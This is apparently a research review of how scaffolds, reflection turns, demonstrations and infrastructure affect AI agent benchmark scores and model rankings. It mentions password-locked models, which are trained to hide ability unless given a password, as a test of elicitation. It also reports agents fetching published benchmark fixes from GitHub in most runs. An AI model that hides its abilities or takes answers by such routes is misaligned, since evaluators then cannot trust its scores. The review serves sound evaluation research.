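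The Network also recommends keeping a record of discarded settings. If an evaluator tries ten reflection prompts but only one set of demonstrations, reflection has ten chances to score well on the tuning tasks, and readers need to know this to judge the comparison. Evaluators should report a negative result with its margin of error. With 500 tasks and an estimated interaction of −1 point, the 95% interval would run from about −5.5 to +3.5. That would rule out the 6-point replacement in the invented example, but not one of 4 or 5 points.

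## How much scaffold choice still moves the scores of current models

A common view is that prompts and scaffolds matter less as models improve, because a strong model plans and checks its work without being told to. Several researchers tested this in 2026 by running the same models in different scaffolds. Because they swapped whole scaffolds, their results cannot isolate the effect of reflection or examples. The results give only a rough limit on how large either effect could be, since the effects of different components can cancel out. For example, a scaffold with a useful review step and a clumsy search tool may score the same as one with neither.

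For older models, scores on coding tasks varied widely between scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public SWE-bench leaderboard and finds a median gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst scores of models listed with at least two scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. However, the leaderboard is not a controlled experiment. Three submissions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, probably because the scaffold's developers kept changing it.

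### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, with 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2. Each model attempted every question three times in each scaffold, for a planned total of 6,255 runs. One scaffold was Inspect's standard ReAct agent. Another had a planner that wrote a plan without using tools and an executor that carried it out. The third added a separate rater:

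1. The planner reads the question and writes a short plan.
2. The actor follows the plan, using tools, and submits an answer.
3. The rater judges whether the answer is correct and in the right format. It accepts the answer or rejects it with a short reason.
4. After a rejection, the planner revises the plan in light of that reason and of what the actor has already tried.

The rater is the part of this experiment most like a reflection turn before submission. Its prompt does not include the correct answer, so it can reject good answers as well as bad ones.

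Before collecting data, Starace registered predictions that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst scaffold at Level 1, and that the strongest models would show smaller gaps than weaker ones. The other two registered predictions were that the scaffold with the rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1, and that planning first would help with questions that involve reading files.

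The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2. The main figures count runs that failed because of a software defect as wrong. The figures in brackets exclude those runs.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner and executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) | 20.2 (26.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) | 9.7 (22.1) |
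| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) | 14.0 (27.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

The defect arose when Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's own programming library did not recognise. It spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Counting these runs as wrong understates the scaffolds' performance, while excluding them could overstate it if the affected questions were unusually hard. For Opus, the gap would still be 14 points if every lost run had failed, so 14 is the safer figure and 28 is an estimate.

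The prediction of a 10-point gap at Level 1 held because of Haiku, which scored 45.9% with ReAct and 22.6% with the planner and executor. The scaffold with the rater beat ReAct at Level 2 for Haiku and Opus, and for Sonnet once Starace removed the defective runs. Its leads for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. The prediction about files failed, but only 16 questions had attached documents, too few for a good test.

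The prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to scaffold choice also failed, at least within the Claude family. Without the defective runs, the gap at Level 1 shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. One possible reason is that Opus already scored above 80% on the easier questions in every scaffold, which left little room for a scaffold to help, while the harder questions left more.

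The pattern is less clear across all five models. The two that did best with ReAct, Gemini and GPT-5.5, had the smallest gaps at Level 2, partly because a model that does well with ReAct has less room to improve in another scaffold.

### Where the 28 points come from

The ReAct agent and the two planning scaffolds all had a shell and Python, but their other tools differed. The ReAct agent had a web browser that it had to navigate page by page. The planning scaffolds had a text editor and a search tool, which used the model developer's own search service where one existed. The 28-point gap for Opus therefore reflects the combined effect of tools and control flow.

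The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them gives a better idea of what the rater contributed. These are the differences at Level 2, excluding the defective runs.

| Model | Change with rater and replanning (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +26.2 | +16.8 to +35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.5 | −4.3 to +11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.3 | −3.5 to +6.6 |
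| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −10.9 | −18.6 to −3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −4.3 | −8.9 to +0.8 |

With the same tools, the gap for Opus almost disappears. The rater scaffold did clearly better only for the weakest model, and clearly worse for Gemini, which had the highest score without it. A reviewer that sometimes rejects correct answers would produce this pattern, since a strong model gives more correct answers that could be rejected. But the prompts also differed, and Haiku did worse with the planner and executor than with ReAct, so its 26 points may partly reflect how badly it did when following a single fixed plan.

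The agents' behaviour also suggests that the difference in tools affected the scores. At Level 2, the ReAct agent made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 in the scaffold with the rater and 6 in the one with the planner and executor. Steering a browser probably takes several calls where a search takes one. After a tool error, agents reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct, 57% with the rater and 51% with the planner and executor. The planner and executor scaffold therefore achieved most of the improvement over ReAct without a rater.

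Reasoning mode was off for every model, which may have made the planning scaffolds look more useful. A model that reasons at length before acting can make its own plan, so a separate planner may add less. Because no model was run with reasoning on, the experiment can't show how much this setting mattered.

### Coding agents in finished products

The main opposing evidence comes from coding. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three scaffolds that programmers already use. Claude Code, the most elaborate, sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step. OpenCode sends about 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and gives the model a single tool for running commands. All three ran without internet access, because in earlier runs DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

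The table gives the percentage solved of 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, excluding the 45 hardest. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs with the same setup. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 cover only the 391 tasks that it completed in all three scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1 | 82.7, 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.7 |
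| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1 | 82.7, 80.9 | 79.3 | 71.5, 70.3 |
| OpenCode | 93.4 | 82.9, 84.3 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

Averaged over the four models, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is good evidence that the most and least elaborate scaffolds were, on average, about equally successful on these tasks. Their scores with a single model could still differ by a few points.

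Liu and Han ran seven models on the 45 hardest tasks and counted how many tasks changed between success and failure from one run to another. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. Swapping the model changed 26%. Most of the tasks that only one scaffold solved in the first run were not solved by that scaffold alone in the second. However, with so few tasks, the comparison would detect a true difference of 13 points between two scaffolds only about half the time.

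Two larger differences involved OpenCode. It scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. Part of the gap with Qwen seems to come from responses that reached their length limit. Claude Code then sent the model a message to continue, but OpenCode did not, and it lost 33 tasks that way.

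Liu and Han then tested that message almost in isolation, on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut-off response or without changing any code. They ran each task twice with Claude Code's continue message and twice without it. The success rate was 63% with the message and 59% without it. That difference could easily be chance, and most of the recovery came from running the tasks again.

For some models, the choice of scaffold affected cost far more than success rate. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

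*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared model developers' own scaffolds with deepagents, which works with models from any company. On 80 private tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. Both differences are 1.25 points, but the 95% intervals for the developer's scaffold minus deepagents run from −10.0 to +7.5 for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5. These results are compatible with no difference or a difference of several points, so they don't show that the scaffolds are equivalent.

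In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, once on each of 50 terminal tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. OpenHands includes explicit verification steps but did no better than OpenCode with either model. All three scaffolds received nearly the same written instructions, including advice on debugging and testing, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of prompts.

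Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Part of this gap probably comes from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's figure for one model works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low to include the full conversation that an agent resends every turn.

*A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a similar result from the HarnessTax study at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers ran seven models in three scaffolds on 60 tasks, three times each, and found that the choice of scaffold shifted success rates by only a few points.

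### Differences that need no change of scaffold

Many of these gaps are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories from three models and two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. They found that an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 points apart in the second. A standard test on the second run alone would have indicated a real difference.

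Computing resources also affect scores. A coding agent installs software, compiles programs and runs tests, and a machine with too little memory may stop it before it finishes. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026) reports a gap of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least resources. ZenML's summary of that study, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), says Anthropic tried six setups. It reports that allowing up to three times the resources each task specified mainly prevented spurious failures, while allowing more than that helped agents solve tasks they had otherwise failed.

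A 6-point gap between two scaffolds' published scores could therefore come entirely from the machines they ran on. Even a controlled study may not remove the problem, because one scaffold can need more memory or time than another. In Arjmandi's experiment, OpenAI's scaffold had less memory than deepagents. Opus reached the 20-minute time limit in 32 of 160 runs with deepagents but in only one with Anthropic's scaffold. Eleven of those 32 runs still passed, because the grader tested whatever code was there when time ran out.

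Variation between runs or in hardware is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 to 28 points on GAIA. Each of those scores is an average of three attempts at 86 questions, and the 95% interval for the 14-point estimate is 7 to 22 points.

### What could reconcile the results

Tools are the most likely explanation. The large gap Starace found for Opus between scaffolds with different ways of reaching the web disappeared when the scaffolds reached it the same way. In the coding studies, every scaffold let the agent run commands, which is enough to read, edit and test code. Liu and Han tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without its shell, and in a version a year older. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 to 37 of the 45 hardest tasks under these conditions, compared with 35 or 36 in the unmodified scaffold. Removing a tool makes little difference if the model can do the same work with another,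 whereas a GAIA agent with poor access to the web may never find the fact it needs.

The type of task also matters. In Arjmandi's study, the average difference between scaffolds for Opus was near zero because two opposite results offset each other. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on 61 tasks from real software projects but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and 19 problems is a small sample, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, since it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds.

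Longer jobs may also reveal differences between scaffolds that single repairs do not. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents had to carry out a series of requests on the same code, and the scaffold started afresh for each request. No scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent with any of the four models tested. GPT-5.6 did equally well in one other scaffold, but the share of series that GLM-5.3-Flash completed was 29 points lower in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in mini-SWE-agent, and it broke working code more often. In Liu and Han's study of single repairs, the same model's scores stayed within 6 points across three scaffolds. The two studies share only one scaffold, so job length may not fully explain the difference.

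Scaffolds also matter more when context is scarce. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a coding agent a window of 20,480 tokens, far less than current models can handle. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks with a scaffold that kept the full record in order, and 72 with one that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Because the second scaffold made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the interventions contributed.

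Scaffold choice can affect models differently even on the same tasks. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each had scores within 2 points of each other across three scaffolds, while Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two. In Starace's experiment, the models that gained most from moving away from ReAct were all from Anthropic. He concludes that a model's family mattered more than its strength. Since the move also changed the search tool, the cause may be how well each family worked with the browser or with its own search service.

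Reasoning settings have less predictable effects. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hardest tasks with thinking on and off. Turning it off lowered the score in mini-SWE-agent by 11 points and raised it slightly in the other two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent scored 8 points above Claude Code with thinking on and 6 points below it with thinking off. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which of the two scaffolds is better depending on this setting, although both gaps are uncertain with only 45 tasks. The result also doesn't support the idea that scaffolds always matter more when a model doesn't reason.

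Finally, a scaffold can fail for reasons unrelated to its design. If the grader never receives the model's work in a usable form, improving the model will not help. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same model in the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

### Does sensitivity shrink as models improve?

The coding results seem to support the common view. The median gap on the old leaderboard was 15.6 points, while most recent comparisons found gaps of a few points. In a particularly clear case, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every run in all three scaffolds, even though the 7 to 9 unsolved tasks left room for a better scaffold to help.

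But the scaffolds improved over the same period. The old leaderboard includes early designs, while the recent studies compare finished products whose developers have had time to fix obvious faults. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to run both old and new models in both old and new scaffolds. If the new models did as well in an early scaffold as in a recent one, the improvement would come from the models.

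Starace's results show that a strong model can still score much lower in an unsuitable scaffold. They don't show that it benefits from more reflection, since Opus did about as well without the rater when it had the same tools. In ToolSandbox, a ReAct prompt changed the scores of four older models by less than one point, which is another reason not to assume that sensitivity to the scaffold depends simply on a model's strength. It seems to depend more on whether the scaffold leaves out something the model needs and can't supply itself.

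### Do models keep their order?

At Level 2 of GAIA, the choice of scaffold affected some models' scores more than others, enough to change which model came first. With the defective runs excluded, GPT-5.5 came first with ReAct, Opus 4.7 with the rater, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the planner and executor.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar problem with worked examples on 15 customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet solved one more task than Claude Haiku in each of three scaffolds without examples, and three more in the few-shot version. The wider lead could mean that the stronger model made better use of the examples, but it may also be noise, because an identical rerun of Sonnet in one scaffold changed its score by two tasks.

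Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well a ranking survives a change of scaffold. They split the variation in scores into several parts:

- σ²_M: lasting differences between models
- σ²_MT: some models suit particular tasks
- σ²_MS: some models suit particular scaffolds
- σ²_e: what remains, including chance

For two scaffolds tested on the same *n* tasks, the reliability is

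ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_MT/*n*) / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/*n* + σ²_MS + σ²_e/*n*)

A ρ of 1 would mean that both scaffolds always ranked the models the same way. As *n* grows, the terms divided by *n* approach zero and ρ approaches σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MS). If models differ as much in which scaffold suits them as in their ability across scaffolds, ρ can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks are used.

Hardy and colleagues estimated that the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. A different scaffold would mostly preserve the order of the models on the benchmarks with the highest reliability, but could change it almost completely on those with the lowest. Individual estimates are imprecise because nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. When the researchers instead ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99.

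*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings stay stable across 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, but that scores are harder to predict. Ndzomga tested whether an evaluator could run fewer tasks and still get the same ranking. For each scaffold in turn, each method chose tasks using results from the other scaffolds, then used those tasks to predict the results of agents in the one left out. With the best methods, the rank correlation between predicted and full scores averaged 0.92. The predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when one agent was left out at a time.

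In that test, every agent kept its own scaffold. The result shows that a smaller set of tasks can rank complete agents, but not that models would keep their order if they were all run on another scaffold. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so most of the variety in scaffolds came from Terminal-Bench.

An evaluator choosing a finished agent can therefore test each model in the scaffold its users will have. Comparing the models themselves requires several scaffolds, and adding more tasks is a poor substitute. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10 if the number of scaffolds stayed the same.

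## When a score understates or overstates what a model can do

Whether an agent's score is too low or too high depends on what it is meant to estimate. A company choosing an agent wants to know how well it will do in daily use, while a safety tester wants to know the most that a determined user could get from the model. A researcher comparing models wants to know which does better under fair conditions. These purposes call for different choices about examples in the prompt and reflection turns, so a score that suits one purpose can be badly misleading for another.

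### What the score is meant to estimate

| Choice | Performance as deployed | The most a determined user could get | Fair comparison between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Those that the product or its users would supply | Any that such a user could write or find | The same for every model, or equal effort to find good ones for each |
| Reflection turns | As in the product | Whatever raises the score on practice tasks | The same turns and budget, or equal tuning effort |
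| Signal that ends retries | One that ordinary users have | One that a determined user could obtain | The same for every model |

Suppose that a zero-shot coding agent solves 40% of tasks, that examples from the same software projects raise this to 52%, and that retrying until hidden tests pass raises it to 60%. The best estimate is 40% for a company whose programmers would simply type a request. It may be 52% if the product retrieves solved problems from the company's own records. The 60% applies only to users who have the tests. However, a score that allows retries can be realistic for an attacker breaking into a server, who can see whether an attack worked and keep trying until one does.

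A fair comparison can mean giving every model the same prompt or spending the same effort on finding a good prompt for each. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define a score for the second meaning. For model *j* and a tuning budget *B*, it is

θⱼ(B) = E[μⱼ(W, âⱼ(B; D))]

Here D is the sample of tasks the evaluator tunes on, âⱼ is the resulting configuration, W is a new task, and μⱼ is the expected score on it. The average is over new tasks and repetitions of the whole tuning process. A fixed prompt, such as the one in a finished product, is the special case without tuning. Comparing models at equal *B* gives each the same tuning effort, while the score at a large *B* comes closer to what a determined user could achieve.

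### Failures that say little about ability

The 2024 guidelines from METR (formerly ARC Evals) mainly address determined users who might get more out of a model than its testers did. Outsiders might fine-tune a model whose weights are public or stolen, and users of a popular service may try many more prompts than a tester can. Under the guidelines, the evaluator therefore makes a basic effort to draw out the model's abilities, reads the failed runs, and sorts the causes of failure into three groups.

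| Group | Meaning | What the evaluator does with it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy repair exists and would work on almost any set of tasks | Repairs it and reruns the task, continues from that point, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious repair exists | Leaves it as a failure, after trying to reduce such failures on practice tasks |
| Tradeoff | An easy repair exists for these tasks but may cause trouble on others | Treats it as spurious, or repairs it on practice tasks and leaves what remains |

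A format error in a zero-shot run is clearly a spurious failure. A worked example might fix it, but so would a more tolerant parser, which gives the agent no help with the task itself. An evaluator comparing models may need a different fix for each, since a change that helps one model can hurt another, as when the ALFWorld instruction helped the Claude models but hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Missing knowledge is harder to classify. METR counts a failure caused by missing knowledge as spurious if one piece of text, added to every prompt, would supply that knowledge, such as an explanation of how the tools work. The failure is real if the agent lacks facts or hints that only particular tasks require. By this rule, giving an ALFWorld agent the list of commands fixes a spurious failure. A demonstration of how to heat an apple is a borderline case, because one prompt can hold a plan for each of the game's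 six task types, but that text would be of little use outside the game.

METR also counts a failure as spurious when the agent submits its work without checking it, on the assumption that a reminder to check would fix the problem. Later experiments cast doubt on that assumption. A reminder raised a web agent's overall success rate but lowered it on map tasks, and repeated audits did not improve a coding agent's score. An evaluator should therefore rerun these attempts with the reminder and score the results, because counting them as successes would assume that checking works.

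METR lists reflection that exhausts the budget as an example of a tradeoff, but its guidelines classify similar failures as spurious or real. The failure is spurious if the agent picks a slow strategy when it could tell that the budget won't be enough, and real if the agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much budget it needs. A single transcript that ends in the middle of a check isn't enough to tell which description fits. If the agent uses too much of its budget on nearly every task, it may only need to see how much remains. If it uses too much on some tasks and stops early on others, the problem is deeper, and an instruction to check less could make the early stopping worse.

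How failures are classified can change the score a great deal. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and fails 10 through format errors, 10 through unchecked submissions, 10 through exhausted budgets and 30 for lack of ability. If every fix worked, fixing only the format errors would raise the score to 50%, and fixing everything except the lack of ability would raise it to 70%. To limit discretion, METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts and check each classification. A spurious behavioural failure should recur, mostly in the same direction, and a careful person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct it.

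### Abilities that appear after training

Some failures persist under every prompt an evaluator tries but disappear after a little training. In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA with PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B, smaller versions of their main model, PaLM-540B. ReAct did worst of the four prompting methods they compared, behind direct answers, chain of thought and acting only. After they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers, ReAct did best of the four. The fine-tuned 8B model beat every prompting method on the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat every prompting method on the 540B model. An evaluator who had only prompted the small models would have concluded that they couldn't use the ReAct loop effectively.

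Training can also improve how an agent reflects. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, taught the small open model Qwen3-8B to recover from errors:

1. They built 557 simulated tool services and inserted faults modelled on 24,510 error messages from real tool calls.
2. Nine models attempted tasks in these services. An analyser compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote general rules for recovering.
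3. With the relevant rule in its prompt, Qwen3-8B continued from the point of failure or started the task again. If a program confirmed that it had succeeded, the researchers removed the rule and trained the model on the result.
4. Reinforcement learning followed, with some of the practice runs in faulty environments.

The table compares the result with the untrained model and with Reflexion, which only adds written critiques to the prompt. All scores are out of 100.

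| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | With Reflexion prompts | Agent-Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 11.4 | 6.8 | 17.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 26.2 | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| BFCL V4 | 40.4 | 42.7 | 52.9 |
| ACEBench | 54.0 | 64.0 | 78.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1 | 75.4 | 82.5 |

Prompted reflection helped on four benchmarks and hurt on VitaBench, which tests long tasks such as food delivery and travel booking. Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to using the same model that failed as the critic. If a tool returns a wrong result that looks valid, nothing in the context contradicts the original plan, and the critique tends to repeat it. About three-quarters of the loss came from in-store services, one of VitaBench's four domains, where the score fell from 24.8 to 11.0, so the explanation may not apply to long tasks in general.

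Agent-Reflex's gains also can't all be due to better reflection. EnvScaler, another model trained from Qwen3-8B on simulated tool tasks, scored 15.8 on VitaBench and averaged 50.9 over the five benchmarks, though its training did not focus on reflection. The untrained model averaged 40.2 and Agent-Reflex averaged 58.6. General practice with tools could therefore account for more than half of the average gain and most of the gain on VitaBench.

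The small models in the PaLM experiment may already have been able to read and reason well enough before fine-tuning, and mainly lacked practice with the ReAct loop. The 3,000 training trajectories could hardly have taught them much about the world. Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought also worked much worse than fine-tuning on searches. Yao and colleagues suggest that training on answers or chains of thought teaches a model to memorise facts, while training on searches teaches it how to look them up. But the trajectories presumably came from the larger model, so the small ones may have copied a search strategy that they could not have devised.

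The training data for Agent-Reflex provides more direct evidence. Qwen3-8B wrote the corrections it later learned from, after a rule in the prompt told it what to do. It could therefore act on good advice before training, at least some of the time. But producing that advice required comparing attempts by nine models, the largest with 284 billion parameters. Training added the ability to recover without being told how, which is what a test of unaided reflection is supposed to measure.

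Whether training reveals an ability or adds one matters less to a safety tester than how much training it takes. If anyone with the weights can add an ability by training on a few thousand examples, an estimate of what a determined user could get from the model should include that ability. For a company that will use the model as it is, the score without that training matters more. METR suggests checking whether an elicitation procedure finds abilities known to be present by trying it on a password-locked model, which developers have trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. A good procedure should reach about the same score with and without the password.

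### How large the elicitation gap has been

Published estimates of the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's measured score and what it could reach, cover much more than examples and reflection. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. It solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. They write that the best scaffolds typically use more computation and include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and retrying.

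The 29-point difference is a rough upper limit on what examples and reflection could have contributed, unless other parts of the better scaffold lowered its score. The 62.2% score is the best result on a public leaderboard, where developers could see the tasks and submit repeatedly, so it may be somewhat too high.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares a general-purpose scaffold with SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the total cost.

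| Model and reasoning effort | General-purpose scaffold | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | 6% ($87) | 54% ($259) |
| o4-mini, high | 2% ($32) | 50% ($248) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 24% ($73) | 54% ($389) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 46% ($400) | 54% ($1,600) |

Opus 4.1 appears far more capable than o4-mini in the general-purpose scaffold, but the two are level in SWE-agent. The 48-point gap between o4-mini's scores in the two scaffolds is more likely to reflect a poor fit between model and scaffold than a lack of programming skill. The SWE-agent runs also cost three to eight times as much, so the extra spending may explain part of each model's gap.

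These gaps vary, so an evaluator can't correct a new score by adding a fixed amount. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that, by January 2026, agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 87% in the best ones. Liu and Han later found no such gap between the simplest and most elaborate of their coding scaffolds, with the strongest model scoring above 90% in both. For Cybench, the forecast gap was only 11 points (55% against 66%), probably because fewer people had tried to improve scores on it. A small gap can therefore mean that the first score was already close to the limit, or that nobody has tried hard to beat it.

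*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the widest survey of published evaluations, examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. It defines a "publication elicitation gap" between the systems a paper tests and the AI that readers will take it to describe. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest model then available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on that index.

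This figure describes the choice of model and leaves out how well the prompt suited it. It also often depends on an assumed test date. Most papers don't state when the tests were run, so the audit usually assumed 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how the effects of poor settings might compound. They start from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, including weaker reasoning, a worse scaffold and no tools, to arrive at 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements from that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The scaffold step, for example, replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation also multiplies the losses as if they were independent, so nine losses of 10% each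 would leave 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the original score. Components can substitute for one another, as two additions to an office agent's scaffold did in *ClawsBench*, so the true loss could be much smaller. The 9.9% should therefore not be used as an estimate for any one model.

### Help that the user would not have

A demonstration that shows the plan for a task can make a score too high. Even if every user could write such a demonstration, few would know which plan the next task needs. The few-shot ALFWorld scores, for example, overstate how well an agent can do when it has to plan by itself. Demonstrations that resemble the test tasks have a similar but milder effect. Gold-label stopping also raises scores by using information that the agent wouldn't have, which readers can easily miss if a report describes the method only as "reflection".

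Repairing spurious failures can have a similar effect, because the agent gets another attempt only at tasks that the answer key marked wrong. When Yang and colleagues' coding agent simply reran its failures, 7% succeeded. At that rate, rerunning 30 failures would add about two successes even if the repair did nothing. The same agent also lost about a third of its successes on a second run, but an evaluator who reruns only failures misses such losses.

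METR intends some of this asymmetry. Under its guidelines, evaluators should not use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score. They may alter and rerun a suspiciously easy task only after finding a clear bug or showing that people now find it easier too. These rules suit a safety test because they make it harder to hide an ability, but they raise the score in an estimate of everyday performance. An evaluator who wants such an estimate can repair the scaffold and rerun every task, including those the agent solved.

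Tuning on the test set gives the agent help that is harder to see, because the final prompt may contain no answers. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting banking requests and solving school math problems. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of selection items, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 other items.

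With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the others. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In related runs, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round truly improved on the instruction they would replace, so the program had many chances to select a rewrite that scored higher only by luck. Two existing prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also overstated their gains with 16 items, by up to 26 and 7 points respectively.

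These experiments used single questions. Agent runs cost much more, so evaluators are more likely to tune agents on small sets. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused items kept the gain from being overstated on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Reporting the best of several configurations

Even without any rewriting, an evaluator who tries several configurations and reports the highest score will tend to overstate it. Suppose that four configurations are equally good and would each solve 40% of all possible tasks. The evaluator tests each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is

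√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

One configuration will usually come out ahead by luck. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of four is on average 1.03 standard errors above zero, the value Hu and Tang use. The expected best score is therefore about 40 + 1.03 × 4.9 = 45%. An evaluator who reports the best score overstates performance by about five points on average, even though no run was manipulated and the configurations are equally good.

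Errors are seldom fully independent, because evaluators normally give all configurations the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all four scores together, so it doesn't affect which is highest. The overstatement from picking the highest score depends on how often the configurations' outcomes differ on the same task. If 13% of tasks change outcome between any two configurations, as in the comparison of coding scaffolds, the error they don't share has a standard deviation of √(0.13 / 2 / 100), or 2.5 points, and the expected overstatement is 2.6 points.

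The table extends the calculation to all 16 combinations of demonstrations and reflection turns, where the largest error averages 1.77 standard errors.

| Expected overstatement (points) | 100 tasks, independent errors | 100 tasks, 13% change outcome | 500 tasks, independent errors | 500 tasks, 13% change outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Best of 16 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

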